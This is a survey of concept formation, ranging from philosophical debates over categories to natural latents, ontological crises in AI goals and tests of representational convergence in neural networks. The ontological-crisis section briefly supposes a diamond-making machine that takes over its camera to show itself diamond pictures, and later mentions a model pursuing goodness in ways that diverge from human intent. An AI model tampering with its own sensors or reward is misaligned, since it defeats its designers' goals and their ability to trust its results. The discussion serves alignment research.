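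Davis allows that calling plant-based substitutes "meat" might be right if it prevented enormous suffering among animals, even though diners would know less about what they had ordered. Alexander could agree, since he also thinks people should weigh what a boundary achieves. The argument does show that people lose information when they choose a boundary for its side benefits. The claim about motives is weaker, because people also choose rough categories to coordinate with each other, as they do in law.

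### Legal and administrative categories

*Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses an 1818 New York trial over whether whales were fish, a dispute about money as well as zoology. According to *The Jonah Treatment*, a merchant objected to a fee on "fish oil" by arguing that a whale is not a fish. The jury found against him, although a leading naturalist had testified that whales are mammals, and the state legislature soon exempted whale oil. In 2022 a Californian appeal court ruled that bumblebees could count as fish under the state's endangered species law, because the relevant legal definition of "fish" includes invertebrates. The judges were deciding which animals the state could protect, not how to classify bees biologically.

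Davis's argument doesn't show that such categories are wrong. A legal definition is partly an instruction, and it helps create the facts it describes. In many countries, people can sign most binding contracts at 18 because the law says so, which makes "adult" an excellent guide to what a court will do. It is a much poorer guide to maturity, since people don't mature overnight when they turn 18. Legislators use age anyway because it is easy to check on a birth certificate, while a person's maturity is open to dispute.

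Davis accepts this reason. Two people who need to share a category may have to base it on something both can observe, even if it puts a quarter of cases in the wrong group. With two equally common groups and the same error rate in each, that test provides only 0.19 bits of information about group membership. It can still be more useful than a more accurate test that only one of them can apply. Officials can sometimes avoid a sharp boundary by using scores, which represent differences by degree. Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues (2025) discuss this contrast in *Comment and Reply*.

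The argument does apply to people who use an administrative label as evidence of something else. If a government stops counting people on training courses as unemployed, the unemployment rate falls even though no one has found a job. A voter who takes the new figure as a sign of a better economy is misled in the same way as an applicant who trusts an inflated job title.

### Redesigning concepts for social ends

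Conceptual engineering is the philosophical project of improving concepts instead of only describing the ones people have. Carnap gave an early account of it, and one of his examples was "fish". Zoologists had replaced the everyday concept, which covered most animals that live in water, with a narrower one that leaves out whales, because they could state more general laws about the animals it covers. Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, simple and fruitful, and similar enough to the old one to take its place. P. F. Strawson objected that someone puzzled by an everyday concept gets no help from a different one.

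Carnap's standards are mostly scientific, but the American philosopher Sally Haslanger also allows moral and political ones. She recommends asking what we want a concept for, and then which concept would serve that purpose best. One of her examples is the word "parent" in letters from schools. Many people think it mainly means a biological parent, but the schools are writing to whoever looks after the child, who may be a grandmother or an older sister. In a well-known paper from 2000, Haslanger proposed defining genders and races by the privileges or disadvantages that people have because of how others perceive their bodies. She wanted concepts that would help explain and end injustice.

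Much of this is compatible with Davis's view. If a school wants to reach the adults who care for its pupils, that purpose makes caring the relevant dimension, but which adults do the caring is a matter of fact. Likewise, if someone wants to explain unequal treatment, who receives it is a matter of fact.

Davis's argument does apply when a redesigned concept keeps its old name. Listeners will keep drawing the old inferences, and some of these will now be wrong. Haslanger's definition of "woman", for instance, excludes any woman whom nobody treats as a subordinate. Haslanger accepts this, but a listener who doesn't know the definition would misunderstand her. Her supporters can reply that the old inferences sometimes do harm, as when a school ignores the grandmother because she isn't a "parent". Whether preventing that harm is worth some confusion is a moral question, so we can't settle it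 by counting the bits a label carries.

### Labels that change the people they describe

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike quarks, can react to how others classify them. They may behave differently because of a label, and experts may then have to revise what they believe about them. Hacking called this a looping effect. His main example was multiple personality, a rare diagnosis until the 1970s. Early patients had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis spread and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more, the average rose, by Hacking's account, to 17 within about ten years. Psychiatrists then treated large numbers of personalities as a normal symptom.

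Classifying things can change them even if they don't understand the label. Khalidi gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to fit human categories. This feedback seriously complicates Davis's argument, which assumes that the clusters already exist when someone chooses a boundary.

Suppose a school picks half of its pupils at random and calls them gifted. At first the label carries no information about who will pass next year's exam. Teachers then give the "gifted" pupils more attention, and 75% of them pass, compared with 25% of the others. The label now carries 0.19 bits of information about the results. A researcher who looked only at the final figures might conclude that the school had found a real division. In a sense the division is now real, but the label's predictive success doesn't justify having introduced it, because the school could have given every pupil the same attention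 and had no such division to predict.

Davis's argument still applies to anyone who says the "gifted" pupils were already different before the school chose them. It does not help the school decide whether to use the label, because using it and not using it lead to different clusters, and accurate categories are possible in either case. Davis admitted in 2020 to not yet understanding how the theory should deal with labels that affect what they describe.

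### Whether everyday categories are ever free of purpose

In a joke told by the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. The person looks, finds none, and learns that the water is in the cells of the eggplant. David Chapman, a former AI researcher who writes about the limits of formal reasoning, named his online book *In the Cells of the Eggplant* after the joke. Chapman argues that whether "there is water in the refrigerator" is true depends on the purpose of the question. It is false for a thirsty person but true for someone who has to keep the inside perfectly dry. He thinks everyday categories are always like this, and that people understand each other because they can usually tell what a question is for.

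Davis can accept most of this, since people's purposes determine which dimensions are relevant. A thirsty person may ask whether there is a bottle of water on the shelf because they want one, but the answer depends on what is on the shelf, regardless of what they want. Chapman agrees that the world has patterns people do not control. He denies only that these patterns have definite edges.

Davis and Chapman disagree about what comes before the choice of dimensions. Davis starts with a list of properties and lets people select from it, but concedes in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* that nobody knows how to list every property a thing has. If Chapman is right, purposes also help determine what counts as one object or one property, so there is no neutral list to select from. Davis's argument does not rule this out, because every calculation in it begins after someone has decided what to measure.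 John Wentworth has suggested that the properties could come from statistical patterns in the world, through what he calls natural latents.

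## When two minds' categories can be translated into each other

Physicists could keep using Fresnel's equation after they gave up the ether, but it is less clear what happens to a goal when the categories in it disappear. Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not what is inside them, build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and the machine's model treats carbon as a basic kind of thing. Then the machine learns nuclear physics, and the basic things in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons. The machine now has to decide what counts as carbon, and whether that includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

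### Goals that outlive their categories

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The machine's goal refers to things in its old model, so the machine cannot use the new model to compare plans until it has translated the goal. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the machine senses, since its sensors stay the same. But a machine whose goal is to see diamonds might take control of its camera and show itself pictures of them.

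De Blanc looked instead for a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the machine could value each new state as much as its old counterpart. With a good map, either model can stand in for the other. If the machine translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

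In de Blanc's test case, a machine models its world as a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The model is then corrected to five squares. A search program ran ten times to find a map from the new squares to the old ones. In the best map it found, each end corresponded to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square corresponded to the old second and third squares with a probability of about half each. With this map, the machine would go to the right-hand end of the new corridor, as most people would expect.

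If its goal had been the third of the four squares, it would go to the fourth of the five. This makes sense if the programmers wanted the goal one step from the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it two steps from the left. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

A machine that could not change its categories would behave much more strangely. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a machine with unlimited computing power that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. It explains the results of nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the output to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. In effect, its goal applies only to carbon atoms without parts, which don't exist.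 It would be more sensible to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, but according to the article, there was no known general formula that would lead a machine to do this.

### Mediation and redundancy

A formula for translating goals would need a translation to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that one must exist under certain conditions. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Quine's indeterminacy argument suggests that these explanations could have little in common.

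A latent variable M mediates between the observations if they are conditionally independent given M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

A mediator between observations accounts for everything they reveal about each other. For instance, when a coin is drawn from a bag and tossed twice, the coin's type mediates between the two tosses.

A variable R is redundant if anyone can work it out from either observation alone:

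R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant in this sense, because it is visible in almost any small patch of a photograph of the frame. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

The main theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. Suppose Bob knows M. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent for him, so the value of R he would get from X₁ is independent of the value he would get from X₂. But the two values are always equal. A quantity can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty about it, so Bob must already know R.

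It follows that Bob can work out Alice's latent from his own whenever hers is natural and his mediates. Conversely, suppose Alice wants to be sure of a translation whatever mediator Bob uses. He might use the whole of X₁, which mediates because once he knows X₁, seeing it again tells him nothing more about X₂. He must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁. He might also use X₂, so he must be able to work out her latent from X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. A translation is therefore guaranteed exactly when Alice's latent is natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each can work out the other's, and the two differ only in their labels.

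### Shared tosses and noisy copies

Suppose Carol tosses a coin and writes the result at the top of two cards. She then tosses a new coin for each card and writes that result at the bottom. The top line is a natural latent because anyone can read it from either card, and once they know it, neither card gives any further information about the other.

Alice remembers only the top line, while Bob remembers everything on the first card. Bob can work out what Alice remembers by ignoring the bottom line, but Alice cannot work out what Bob remembers. The guarantee applies only to Alice's latent, because Bob's is not redundant.

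Now suppose each card shows one result, heads or tails equally often, and the two cards agree 90% of the time. No exact natural latent exists. All four combinations sometimes occur, so a variable that people could always read from either card would have to take the same value in every case. Such a variable carries no information, so it cannot explain why the cards usually agree.

Alice might think Carol tossed a hidden coin and copied the result onto each card, with a 5.3% chance of error each time. Bob might think Carol tossed a coin for the first card and copied it onto the second, with a 10% chance of error. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the cards, and both their latents mediate. But the first card does not reveal Alice's hidden coin with certainty, and Bob has no other information about it.

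The theorem also covers approximate cases. Let ε_M be the information, in bits, that one observation still gives about the other for someone who knows M. Let ε_R be the most uncertainty about R that either observation leaves. Then the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_M + 2ε_R

A latent is approximately natural if both of its errors are small. None of the obvious candidates for the cards meets this condition, but Alice's hidden coin does if Carol copies it five times onto each card.

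| Observations | Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with the same top line | The top line | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Single results that agree 90% of the time | The first card | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| The same | Alice's hidden coin | 0 bits | 0.30 bits |
| The same | A constant | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Five noisy copies on each card | Alice's hidden coin | 0 bits | 0.008 bits |

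With five copies, anyone whose latent fully explains the connection between the cards can work out the hidden coin to within 0.016 bits. Larger observations often help because errors in individual copies tend to cancel out.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more frequent side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. According to the theorem, the bias must determine the more frequent side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

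Which side of the coin came up more often is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Someone who knows only that heads came up more often will still learn a lot about the second batch from hearing that the first had 900 heads.

Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a weaker kind of redundancy, which requires only that each observation give as much information about the latent as both together. This allows the latent to include irrelevant noise. For example, Alice could add the result of a private die roll to her label for Carol's cards. Neither card is informative about the die, so each still gives as much information about the label as the pair does, but Bob could never work out the whole label.

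They conjectured that wherever a latent nearly meets the weaker condition, another nearly meets the strict one. They published a proof in 2025, but Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work, as described in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof followed in August 2026, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Researchers can therefore search data for the weaker kind of latent, which is easier to detect, and infer that a translatable one exists too.

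### Temperature and carbon

The standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observations are the exact states of two small regions that are far apart. Each region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. The speeds of the molecules in a cubic millimetre of ordinary air, for instance, determine it to within about two millionths of a degree. Someone who already knows the temperature and pressure learns almost nothing about the positions and speeds of molecules in one region by examining the other, because collisions have scrambled the details. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

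This helps explain why some categories survive when a theory fails. Chemists who believed in caloric could measure a gas's temperature in any part of the gas. Modern physicists explain the same measurements by the motion of molecules, and they can work out the temperature from the average energy of that motion. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check whether their concepts are natural latents to see which are likely to survive in future theories. The guarantee covers temperature but not caloric, and it holds only if the new theory agrees with the old one about the relevant observations.

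Carbon is a similar case. Suppose a chemist observes how a pure sample of an element reacts with other substances and what colours of light it gives off when hot. The chemist can identify the element from either observation, and once they know the element, one observation gives little further information about the other. A nuclear physicist who predicts both must therefore have something in their model that determines whether a sample is carbon, and it turns out to be the number of protons.

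Carbon-14 reacts in almost the same way as ordinary carbon, so a category based on these observations would include both. Observations of weight and radioactivity would separate them. The machine could find both categories in its new model and still be unable to tell which one its programmers meant. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone might know everything about the chimpanzee's brain and still wonder how much to care about it, because nobody had to decide this when the only clear examples of persons were humans. A theorem about prediction can show that a translation exists, but the choice between two good translations of a goal depends on the goal's purpose.

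### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis goes well beyond the theorem. The hypothesis is that the world contains many natural latents, that human concepts such as "dog" and "tree" roughly correspond to them, and that most capable minds will come to use them. For example, what dogs have in common is roughly a natural latent between individual dogs. One can learn dog anatomy from any small group of dogs, and someone who already knows it well learns little more about one group's anatomy by examining another.

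The mathematics gives some reason to expect minds to find natural latents. A natural latent carries the least information of any mediator, so it suits a mind with little memory that has to predict one part of the world from another. It also carries the most information of any redundant variable, so it suits a mind that cannot rely on any single observation. These properties would make natural latents useful, but they don't prove that learning will produce them.

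Wentworth and Lorell also point out that children can learn a new word from a handful of examples. They infer that children must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word, much as Quine did when he argued for an inborn sense of similarity. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but because children and their parents have similar brains, it is weak evidence about other kinds of minds. Similarities between the representations in different neural networks may be more informative.

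### Agreeing on the observations

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the probability of every combination of observations. Suppose Alice uses the words green and blue and Bob uses grue and bleen, but both expect emeralds in 2031 to look like today's. If each observation includes its date, Bob is only relabelling what Alice sees. Relabelling does not change any probabilities, so the same latents are natural in both languages. This is an advantage over Gärdenfors's test, which depends on the choice of dimensions. But if Bob expects emeralds to look blue from 2030 on, he and Alice have answered Goodman's question differently, so they make different predictions and the theorem does not apply to them.

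Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. Carol's two cards, which share a top line, contain four written results. Normally each card is one observation, and the natural latent is the top line. Someone could instead treat the two top lines as one observation and the two bottom lines as the other. These two observations are independent, so only a constant is a natural latent, and the shared toss is no longer part of the explanation.

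Defenders answer that nature provides a strongly preferred way to divide things, because causes act locally. Nobody's eyes combine light from five distant places into a single signal. Locality is a good reason to treat two regions of a gas as separate observations. But physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, which depends on all the particles, and each particle's distance from that centre. Defenders would need to explain which of these descriptions are acceptable, and why.

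Chapman's objection to Davis therefore still has some force. Natural latents could supply properties that do not depend on anyone's purposes, but only after someone has decided what counts as one observation.

### Whether temperature depends on choices

Some critics argue that even temperature depends on human choices. To calculate the entropy of a gas by counting its possible states, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of positions and speeds into cells. Replacing exact states with these broader groups is called coarse-graining. Classical physics doesn't determine how large the cells should be, and different cells give different entropies, so the critics conclude that people impose the large-scale description.

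This is less serious for temperature than it sounds. If a physicist halves the size of every cell, the entropy of every state of the gas rises by the same amount. Temperature depends on how much the entropy changes when the energy changes, so it stays the same. The critics also point out that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature while having nothing in common microscopically. But if the two share a container for long enough, one can work out the temperature from either, as redundancy requires.

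The choice of scale matters more. Soon after someone opens a window, one side of the room is colder than the other, and no single number is redundant across the whole room. Two regions very close together share details of passing sound waves that distant regions do not. Dividing the same air differently therefore gives different natural latents. Pluralist realists could welcome this, since each latent captures a real pattern, but it counts against the idea that natural latents would give every mind one complete inventory.

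### Different sensors and different goals

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the claim that different minds will converge on the same categories. In one of its examples, two machines are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the machine with the colour camera is likely to develop the category "blue".

In another example, a machine plays a game on a 6 × 6 grid of squares, each randomly black or white. It moves around the grid and can change the colour of any square it visits. It scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A machine with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for every square, and would not need any categories. One with little memory would probably learn "top half" and "bottom half". A third machine, with just as little memory, scores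 points for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle. It would learn "edge" and "middle" instead, although it sees the same grid.

The post concludes that minds will share categories only if they have similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals. With so many conditions, the hypothesis nearly reduces to the claim that identical minds share the same categories.

In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis accepts that the surroundings must be similar, but not the other conditions. The defender argues that different sensors delay agreement without preventing it, since people cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light but discovered both as their abilities grew. Another commenter mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak using other senses.

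The defender also says that goals can differ as long as they reward general-purpose abilities. A weak or specialised mind may use only some of the natural categories, and a mind with enormous computing power could simulate every particle and do without them. But any mind that reasons correctly about many things with little computation should rely on the natural categories. The defender adds that if capable minds under different pressures did not converge, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

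The grid game is a poor test of that claim. The squares start with independent random colours, so no square gives any information about another, which leaves nothing for a natural latent to capture. All the useful categories come from the scoring rules. If the second and third machines played on the same grid, as one commenter suggests, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves. The simulations by Berke and colleagues fit the defender's view better, since animals with many different needs usually evolved categories that preserved the order of the world. But those animals all lived in one simple world and had the same kind of senses.

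### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that different minds often develop the same categories, but argues that this happens because they learn from similar surroundings under similar pressures. If those change, the categories may diverge. The essay compares this to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. They also all have backbones, whereas squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

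Some of the pressures that shape categories are nearly universal. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and momentum are often enough to predict where it will go. Because storing and processing information always takes resources, even aliens would probably have arithmetic, geometry and some concept of a solid object, according to the essay. They would probably share "chair" or "promise" with us only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

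Its main evidence that agreement can be fragile comes from programs that label photographs. These usually agree with people about what a picture shows, but a change too slight for most people to notice can make a program confident that an apple is a toaster. Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, and a colleague trained programs to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. These programs were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, to make a program label an elephant a dinosaur, one had to colour it green and add spikes. The essay concludes that humanlike visual categories depend partly on how a program handles scale and partly on the pictures it learns from.

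This shows that agreement on ordinary cases can hide a difference between two categories. It is weaker evidence against natural abstractions, because the original programs learned only to label photographs, and defenders of natural abstractions are talking about minds with much more general abilities. The programs that had to handle several resolutions became more humanlike, which defenders could cite as support.

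One defender replied that the essay had not clearly explained how a category that reflects the world differs from one that similar learners happen to share. According to this reply, the pressures that matter for natural abstractions are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and nearly every mind faces them. The defender would not call a category natural if two minds also needed similar bodies or social lives to share it. The two sides therefore agree about arithmetic and solid objects, and differ mainly over how many other categories two minds would share if they had only those pressures in common.

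Moral categories are an important case. The essay mentions that some people think Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 learned a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. If the concept is only convergent, the model might agree with people in almost every familiar situation but disagree when it pursued goodness very hard in unfamiliar ones, as the diamond machine might when it encountered carbon-14. The defender who called the basic pressures universal guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

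## Whether neural networks converge on one representation

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different minds will come to use many of the same categories. Researchers can test such predictions on neural networks by comparing the lists of numbers inside one network with those inside another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either will come to represent that world.

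### Three proposed causes and an idealised world

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked, and propose three causes for the convergence. The first is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, much as animals with many needs evolved more similar categories in Berke and colleagues' simulations. The second is that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. The third is that training favours simple solutions, which rules out many elaborate ones a large network could otherwise learn.

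They also worked out an idealised case. Suppose a network learns which things tend to occur close together in time. Under some common training methods, the similarity between the network's lists for a and b approaches a constant plus

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), is high if two things occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, if dolphins appear in 10% of scenes and open sea in 10%, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 8%, the PMI is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If every event has a unique image and a unique description, the probabilities are the same for images as for descriptions, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

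Real captions, by contrast, leave out most of what a picture shows, and a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect agreement between two networks to be limited by how much information their data share. They also allow that a network built for one narrow purpose might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

### Counting shared neighbours

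Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures on Wikipedia and the captions that go with them. They gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose lists of numbers were most similar, and did the same for its caption. The nearest-neighbour overlap score is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks, then

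score = average over all i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of items in both sets.

Suppose two very simple networks represent each animal by a single number, and k is 1.

| Animal | Image network | Language model | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0 | 0 | Tuna | Tuna |
| Tuna | 1 | 1 | Shark | Shark |
| Dolphin | 2.5 | 5 | Tuna | Cow |
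| Cow | 6 | 7 | Dolphin | Dolphin |

The two networks give the same nearest neighbour for every animal except the dolphin, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated networks would also share some neighbours by chance. If we count the k nearest neighbours of each of n items, a neighbour in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1). This is 1/3 for the four animals, with one neighbour each, and 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

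Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image networks. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the two networks shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. This is 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 image networks with each other and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations.

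### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on similarity because they have more layers or represent each input with a longer list of numbers, regardless of what they have learned.

The first mainly affects measures that compare all the similarities at once. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarity between every pair of items in each network and scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. If the lists contain only random numbers, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the length of each list and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, that is about 0.11 for lists of 128 numbers and 0.5 for lists of 1,024. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on list length.

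The second problem is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best match tends to score higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the comparison hundreds of times. They found the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, then rescaled the original scores so that this threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

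They applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. But exact distances did not match across networks, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging only on which things are near each other. They named it after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. The new hypothesis is a weaker version of the old one, since two networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

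### Agreement in larger datasets

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image networks and language models still agree about which items are similar when a dataset contains millions of them. Its main comparison used one image network and one language model. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only a few cars, almost any sensible network will group them together. In a set of millions, a network has to rank thousands of cars by their similarity to a given car. An image network may then rank a car photographed from the same angle highest, while a language model ranks a caption about the same model of car highest.

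| Items to choose neighbours from | Score for 10 neighbours | Score for 1 neighbour | Chance level for 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | Less than 0.000001 |

The scores in the larger dataset are still far above chance, but the two networks now share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Large datasets don't always produce such low scores. When Koepke and colleagues compared two image networks or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text also held up when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the dataset. The networks therefore form similar broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the things within them differently.

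Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still agree more with image networks. They tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models scored higher than the old ones, but their agreement with image networks levelled off. The old trend predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than assuming the average for all of them. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. All the image networks came from a single family, so the check doesn't show what would happen if image networks improved as well.

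Information missing from the captions explains part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that agreement rose with length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the correlation between an image network's distances and a language model's was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two image networks. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes.

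This is a problem for anyone who expects all networks to end up with one complete scheme, but much less of a problem for pluralist realists. Two photographs of cars can be taken from the same angle or show the same model, and both similarities are real.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours at a small scale and similarities at a large scale, so their result could be due to either the scale or what they compared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by adding a large-scale measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length.

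The tree for the four animals is the same in both networks. It links the shark to the tuna, the tuna to the dolphin and the dolphin to the cow. However, the dolphin's nearest neighbour differs between the networks, and so does the length of the link between the tuna and the dolphin, which is 1.5 in the image network and 4 in the language model.

You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs of networks and the same correction for chance. The overlap between trees was well above chance for every pair, and it generally rose with network size, as the neighbour score did. They then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. At a fairly strict setting, where a 1% difference reduced the credit for a link to 37%, the neighbour and tree scores both fell to about 6% of their original values. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger networks also shrank.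 You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

However, the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that such links made up about 88% of the tree links that image networks and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score and is weak evidence of large-scale agreement.

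Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting conclusions of these studies by arranging their criteria in order of strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest is agreement on all distances. Next is agreement on the order of all distances, from shortest to longest, which guarantees agreement on both neighbours and trees. Neither of these guarantees the other. In the example of the four animals, the networks agree on the tree but not on the dolphin's nearest neighbour. Conversely, two networks can agree on every neighbour within separate clusters of items but link the clusters through different items. The Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest criterion, but the original evidence for it used one of the weakest.

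They also found that a larger dataset makes the neighbour test stricter, because the ten nearest items are closer together. In their own tests, each doubling of the dataset reduced the score between an image network and a language model by about a third, and the score between two image networks by about 14%. They conclude that the fall Koepke and colleagues observed comes at least partly from this change of scale. The two papers are largely compatible here, since both find that images and text agree better on coarse distinctions than on fine ones.

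Shi and colleagues' more serious objection to Gröger and colleagues is that the correction for chance can itself remove or reverse a trend, because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. They therefore regard convergence on a large scale as an open question.

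The neighbour score is also sensitive to how it is calculated. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large numbers in each list before comparing the networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and compared the middle layers, the correlation between size and the neighbour score in one family of networks went from 0.84 to −0.92. Image networks and language models clearly agree more than chance would predict, but the evidence that they agree more as they grow is much weaker.

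### Agreement without learning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became detectable, and 0.274 in the later layers. They concluded that the models encode a question in similar ways but work out the answer differently. The size of the drop in CKA is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers.

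The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If agreement came from a better grasp of reality, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right, but Usama and Chang found this only for mathematics. The neighbour score showed the same overall pattern, so the length of the lists probably doesn't explain it.

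In their most surprising result, untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models, and also shared more neighbours. One likely reason is that two texts with many of the same words will produce similar numbers in almost any network of this type. High agreement between language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same things about the world. This explanation works less well for pictures and captions, because a photograph of a dolphin and the word "dolphin" share no surface features.

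### What a representation is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even perfect agreement would not show what the networks represent. The argument relies on a problem Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about either dogs or horses in bad light, and the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. So correlation with dogs is not enough to make the state about dogs.

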